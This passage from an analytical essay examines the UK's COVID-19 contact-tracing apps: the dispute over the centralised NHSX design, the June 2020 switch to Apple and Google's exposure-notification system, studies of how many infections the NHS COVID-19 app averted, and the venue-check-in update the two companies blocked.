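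More complicated versions could in principle count how many warned contacts became infected without showing anyone the graph. The three organisations would have to be independent, because they could reconstruct the data if they worked together. Someone would also have to decide which calculations to allow. Crowcroft named SafeTrace, Jana and Sharemind as possible systems but did not work out a design. On the same slide, he gave the other option as "trust NHS not to be bozos".

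Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer whom the health service was consulting about the app, was less willing to do that. In *Contact Tracing in the Real World*, an April post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, he recognised the "overwhelming force" of the public-health arguments for a centralised system. He agreed that officials might need to adjust the app weekly or even daily, and thought decentralised systems were too hard to update. But over 25 years he had seen the NHS build systems badly and repeatedly break its promises about privacy, most recently in the scandal over patient data and Google DeepMind. He feared the country might never get rid of the new system. He also suspected tracing apps were mostly a way to be seen doing something, and wanted the effort to go into tests, ventilators and field hospitals instead.

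The public seems to have trusted the NHS more than Anderson did. The University of Birmingham's *Should the NHS lead the UK’s contact tracing app?* reported that most of the 2,167 people surveyed would generally be prepared to use a centralised app if the NHS ran it. *Track, trace and trust* (Yesberg, Pósch and colleagues, 2020) also found more support for a centralised NHS system than for a decentralised one. Survey answers are weaker evidence than installations, but these count against the April signatories' assumption that fear of surveillance would stop people from using the app. They don't address Anderson's objection, because the NHS could mishandle data even if people trusted it.

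Crowcroft did not extend this trust to every kind of tracking. In *C-19 Smart Phone Apps*, a set of slides for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, he called contact tracing by mobile-phone mast a "Bad Idea" for developing countries, although he accepted using aggregate mast data to map gatherings. His advice on immunity passports was "Forget it", because there was no vaccine and infection might protect people for less than three months. Yet he had designed a related system with Chris Hicks, David Butler and Carsten Maple in *SecureABC* (2020), which the later NHS deck cites. A health provider signs a certificate stating that the holder has antibodies, and the holder can show it without the provider finding out. The four researchers avoided the word "immunity", called the technique controversial, and thought their own principles probably ruled out barring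 people without a certificate from public transport.

### Did the case contradict the April statement?

The *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020) makes an exception for less private designs that make an app more effective. Of Crowcroft's arguments, tuning fits this exception best, because it would make the warnings more accurate and in May nobody seemed to have a good decentralised substitute. Crowcroft's suggestion in July makes the need for a central server less clear.

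Whether modelling qualifies depends on the app's purpose. In July Crowcroft argued that recording the contacts of infected people served the same primary purpose as warning them, so using the stored data for public-health statistics did not change that purpose. The statement allows apps to "support public health measures", which could cover such statistics. It is less likely to cover a project on long-term immunity, especially as the exception requires an end date and NHSX had set none for the research data.

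However, the exception doesn't remove the conflict with the signatories' demand to reject any system that could reconstruct the social graph. In his post, Crowcroft says one advantage of the server is that epidemiologists could run models on that graph, but he doesn't mention the statement or explain why he had signed it. Secure multi-party computation might have allowed some of the same research without giving anyone the graph, but the server he defended could read every code uploaded to it.

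## Why did the UK change design, and which arguments did that bear out?

The central server that Crowcroft defended was never used nationally. On 18 June 2020, about six weeks after his post, the government announced it would stop work on the NHSX app and build one based on exposure notification. Simon Thompson, a former Ocado executive who had just taken over the project, had recommended the change with Matthew Gould three days earlier. Thompson gave this account in *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

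In *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, the UK government gave a technical reason for the change: the app did not reliably detect contacts on some operating systems, and NHSX could not solve this alone.

### Why the NHSX app missed iPhones

According to The Week's *Coronavirus*, Apple limits an iPhone app's access to Bluetooth while the app is in the background, partly to save the battery and partly to prevent abuse. A contact-tracing app is in the background most of the time, on a locked phone in someone's pocket. If two iPhones came near each other with the NHSX app in the background on both, each could fail to detect the other. Engineers tried several workarounds to keep the app active, but they did not work well enough.

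The Independent reported that, in tests, the NHSX app detected 75% of contacts on Android phones but only 4% on iPhones. Exposure notification detected 99% on both. These figures contradict Crowcroft's assurance in May that the NHSX app's Bluetooth worked. He had allowed that it might miss some contacts, but it missed 96% of those on iPhones.

NHSX may have been close to a fix. On 5 August Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, emailed Thompson that members of the original team believed they had solved the technical problems. Thompson forwarded the email to Dido Harding, the head of NHS Test and Trace, and carried on with the new app. The claim came from people who had worked on the old app, and Thompson gives no test results, so it is unclear whether a centralised app could have worked on iPhones.

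According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2020), exposure notification in June did not estimate distance in the way the government needed, whereas the NHSX app measured it accurately. Bodies and clothing weaken a Bluetooth signal, so a phone in a pocket one metre away can look like a phone in someone's hand three metres away. Engineers can improve a poor distance estimate later, but they can do nothing with an encounter that neither phone recorded. The government offered Apple and Google its own work on distance, and admitted that their system was not yet a viable solution either.

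### What the switch implied about privacy

With full access to the iPhone's Bluetooth, a centralised app might have detected just as many contacts as a decentralised one, so the detection rates are not evidence that a central server was dangerous. Officials also did not concede that the critics had been right about privacy.

However, privacy was part of the reason NHSX lacked that access. SCL's *The NHS contact tracing app*, a post-mortem from a British society for technology lawyers, points out that Apple and Google allowed only decentralised apps to use exposure notification because of privacy concerns. This policy prevented NHSX from combining the companies' reliable Bluetooth with a central server. Matt Hancock blamed Apple. In remarks quoted in PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app ditched after it detected only 4% of contacts*, he said its software prevented effective contact tracing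 on iPhones "unless you're using Apple's own technology".

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had also written to Gould on 5 June. According to Thompson, the regulator was not satisfied that NHSX had dealt with its concerns about the first app. One problem was that the app could not support people's legal right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. This was probably a side effect of NHSX's own precautions, since it is hard to check who is asking when the server identifies people only by random numbers. The second app avoided the problem by keeping contact records off the server. Thompson does not say that the letter caused the switch, but the letter shows that privacy was still an unsolved problem for NHSX in June.

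Two of the arguments for the first app had also weakened by then. In April Gould had told MPs that waiting for Apple and Google would cause a considerable delay, but the companies released their tools in May, and a month later the NHSX app still wasn't ready for national use. Officials had also argued that, because tests were scarce, the app had to act on reported symptoms and needed a central server to catch false reports. By 18 June the government said it had nationwide testing capacity, so an app could wait for a positive result, although this would still delay warnings.

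### Crowcroft's reaction

Crowcroft did not comment on the announcement on his blog, where he posted nothing between 26 May and 3 July. He returned to the subject on 9 July in "update on centralised v. decentralised contact tracing apps", a post about who distrusted whom. He argued that by assuming some users would lie about their symptoms, the designers of the centralised app had told the public that it was not trusted. He said decentralised systems carried a "hidden toxic message" that people shouldn't trust their health service, even though they would have to rely on it if they fell ill. He worried that either design might increase distrust of health science and help the anti-vaccine movement.

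On 22 July he defended decentralised apps, arguing that reports about the Swiss, German and Irish apps had confused what the apps did with what Apple's and Google's operating systems did with location data. He pointed readers to the Irish app's published code and to Irish researchers' measurements of the data that various European apps sent. He also thought that critics who worried about distance were using the wrong standard, and that the apps should be judged by how many of the people warned turned out to be infected and how many others had to isolate unnecessarily.

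### The second app

The new app, NHS COVID-19, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Scotland had decided to build its own. The app matched contacts on users' phones and warned people after a contact tested positive. Users could also check their symptoms, order a test, look up the risk level in their postcode district, and check in to pubs and other venues by scanning a QR code. The phone stored the list of venues. If health officials judged that a venue had been risky at a particular time, the app alerted people who had been there.

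By 13 October people had downloaded the app 17.5 million times, equivalent to 36% of adults. Developing and running it from July to October cost £12 million.

Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute led the work on estimating distance. An update on 29 October used the latest version of Apple and Google's software to improve the estimates, according to the UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*. Thompson reported that the improved algorithms scored about 0.85 for the area under the ROC curve, the curve Crowcroft had wanted to use. This means that if you pick one real close contact and one other contact at random, the algorithm ranks the real one higher about 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

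Engineers can do this kind of tuning with test phones at known distances, so it doesn't need a record of who met whom. Estimating the risk at each distance does need data on infections, and the app started with weak data. In August Thomas House, a statistician at Manchester, followed the references behind the app's risk scores and complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to DHSC press release on Test & Trace app* that they led back to Chinese data from early February. Crowcroft had wanted a central server partly so that NHSX could replace such estimates with measurements from the UK.

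### How many infections did it prevent?

Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues, including Fraser, published the first national evaluation in *Nature* in 2021. They used two methods to estimate the app's effect over its first three months.

In the first method, the researchers used a model to estimate how many recipients of the app's roughly 1.7 million warnings were infected, and how many people each of them would otherwise have infected. They then added the later cases that those infections would have caused. In the second method, they compared case numbers in areas where many people used the app with those in similar areas where fewer did.

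Michelle Kendall, a statistician who worked on the evaluation, wrote in a March 2026 retrospective that the app reduced cases by about 14% on one method and 25% on the other. Each extra percentage point of uptake reduced infections by 0.8% according to the model and by 2.3% according to the comparison. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts, summarises the results as somewhere between 100,000 and 900,000 cases averted.

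Neither method is an experiment. People in areas with high uptake may have been more careful in other ways, which would make the app look more effective than it was. The researchers chose similar areas to reduce this problem, but they couldn't measure caution directly. The model depends on how many people stayed at home after a warning, which is also hard to observe.

Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the analysis to the app's first year. Their central estimates were that the app averted 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and nearly 10,000 deaths. Under other plausible assumptions, the estimate of cases averted ranged from 450,000 to 1.4 million. Some of these researchers worked for Zühlke, the company that built the app, or for the UK Health Security Agency, and Fraser had advised NHSX, so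 the study isn't an independent audit.

The estimates also leave out the harm from unnecessary isolation. According to Wymant and colleagues, about 6% of the people warned in the first three months later tested positive, close to the 5% that Ackland and Ackland had expected. Most of the others probably stayed at home needlessly, and some lost income. Still, Kendall wrote that people who received a warning were always at least twice as likely to be infected as a randomly chosen person.

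These results support Crowcroft's claim that an app could help with far fewer users than 60% of the population. About 16.5 million people used the app regularly, according to *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*, a review of such systems. That is roughly 28% of the population of England and Wales. If people mixed at random, both people would have had the app in about 8% of encounters (0.28²). But small reductions accumulate, because preventing an infection also prevents those it would have led to. If an app cuts the number of people each case infects by 2%, the tenth round of infections will be about 18% smaller than without the app, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

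The results also show that an app can prevent many infections without a central record of contacts. This doesn't refute Crowcroft, who had accepted that a decentralised app could warn people. The results can't show which design would have prevented more infections, because the centralised app never ran nationally. On the Isle of Wight, the epidemic eased quickly after NHSX launched the centralised app there alongside a wider testing and tracing programme. But Kendall and her colleagues had too little data to prove that the programme, let alone the app, was the cause.

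### What could researchers measure without a social graph?

The second app sent the health service anonymous statistics, such as whether the user had received a warning and whether they later tested positive. For users who had received warnings, it also sent measurements of the risky encounter. Researchers could therefore connect the length and closeness of an encounter with a later test result, without learning who the other person was.

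Ferretti and colleagues used this data in 2023 to study 7 million contacts the app had warned. The median encounter lasted 0.7 hours, but the median for those that led to infection was 6 hours. Households accounted for about 6% of contacts and 40% of transmissions. The app's risk scores also predicted infection well. This is much of what Crowcroft had wanted for tuning the warnings, and he had thought it nearly impossible without central data.

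However, the researchers studied only people whom the app had warned. In the earlier example with 5,000 contacts, they could have found the 150 infected people above the threshold but not the 80 below it. The health service could count unwarned users who tested positive, but it could not tell which of them had caught the virus in an encounter that scored too low to trigger a warning. The researchers also published their findings more than three years after House's complaint about outdated estimates. A central server might have allowed faster adjustments, although officials may have had the results before publication.

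Epidemic modellers learned more from the app than the dispute of 2020 would have suggested. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Kendall, Ferretti and colleagues used the app's data to separate changes in how often people met from changes in how infectious they were. They could estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, at least five days earlier than other methods could. They also detected the effect of the men's European football championship in summer 2021. Extra infections on match days made up 29% of all transmissions the app recorded during the tournament, and England's and Wales's matches produced separate spikes.

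The new design also kept a basic form of hotspot detection. Users entered a postcode district when they registered, and Thompson said that combining this with test data could reveal local outbreaks. The health service could see that a district had a problem, but it needed more information to identify the pub or workplace responsible.

Other items on Crowcroft's list, such as tracing infections backwards and measuring how long immunity lasts, did need linked records, which the new app's server did not keep.

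The missing data also made the app harder to evaluate. Kendall attributed much of the gap between the 14% and 25% estimates to how little data the app collected, a limit meant to protect privacy. A social graph would have reduced some of the uncertainty by showing more of who infected whom. But an evaluation also has to estimate what people would have done without the app, and a social graph would not have shown that.

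### The update that Apple and Google blocked

In April 2021 the government prepared an app update for the reopening of shops and outdoor hospitality in England. Until then, the list of venues a user had visited had stayed on their phone. The update would have asked users who tested positive to upload the list, so officials could warn others who had been to the same places.

Apple and Google refused to release the update, BBC News reported. Their terms banned any app that used exposure notification from collecting location data, even with the user's consent. The previous version stayed in the app stores. Scotland had put venue check-in into a separate app that did not use exposure notification, so the ban did not apply to it.

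The signatories of the April 2020 statement could take this as a success. They had wanted apps that could not collect more data than necessary, and the two companies had stopped a government from extending one. The companies did this through their terms. The cryptography could not have done it, because a decentralised protocol does not prevent an app from uploading a list of pubs. This supports Crowcroft's view that technical design can't prevent mission creep without rules to back it up.

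It also shows that two companies were making the rules. They overruled an elected government that wanted to use data from consenting patients to trace outbreaks, which was arguably the app's original purpose. They also decided who could take part, since their system did not run on iPhones older than the 6S, which went on sale in 2015. Thompson recalled that only about 80% of the smartphones in use were compatible with the app.

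### Did the public prefer a decentralised app?

The best direct evidence comes from 2020 surveys that offered people a choice of designs, and these found more support for a centralised app run by the NHS. But respondents were judging descriptions and might have felt differently about a working app. Later surveys can't settle which design people preferred. For example, *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (2026) draws on eight rounds of questions that began two weeks after the launch, when people in England and Wales had only a decentralised app to judge.

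Thompson believed that confidence in privacy was critical to uptake. When his team tested the new app in Newham, a diverse borough of east London, the main barriers were that people hadn't heard of it, didn't know about its privacy protections or didn't believe in them, and didn't trust the government. A decentralised design can't reassure people who don't know about it or doubt that it works as promised. On the Isle of Wight, 84% of respondents had strongly supported extending the centralised app to the rest of the UK, although some had concerns about privacy.

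Other countries' experience doesn't show that decentralised apps attract more users either. Before the launch, Thompson's team found that adoption abroad ranged from 3% in Italy, which had a decentralised app, to 24% in Australia, which had a centralised one. The UK then did better than both, but it also ran a large advertising campaign and gave people other reasons to install the app. Thompson thought venue check-in was a major one, and by mid-October venues had created more than 670,000 QR posters.

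### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry found that digitally excluded people had trouble using the apps, and that many people told to isolate had too little financial and practical support. It recommended a UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation with reliable financial help. Both problems would have affected either design, since a warning can't reach someone without a suitable phone and does little good if the person who receives it can't afford to stay at home.
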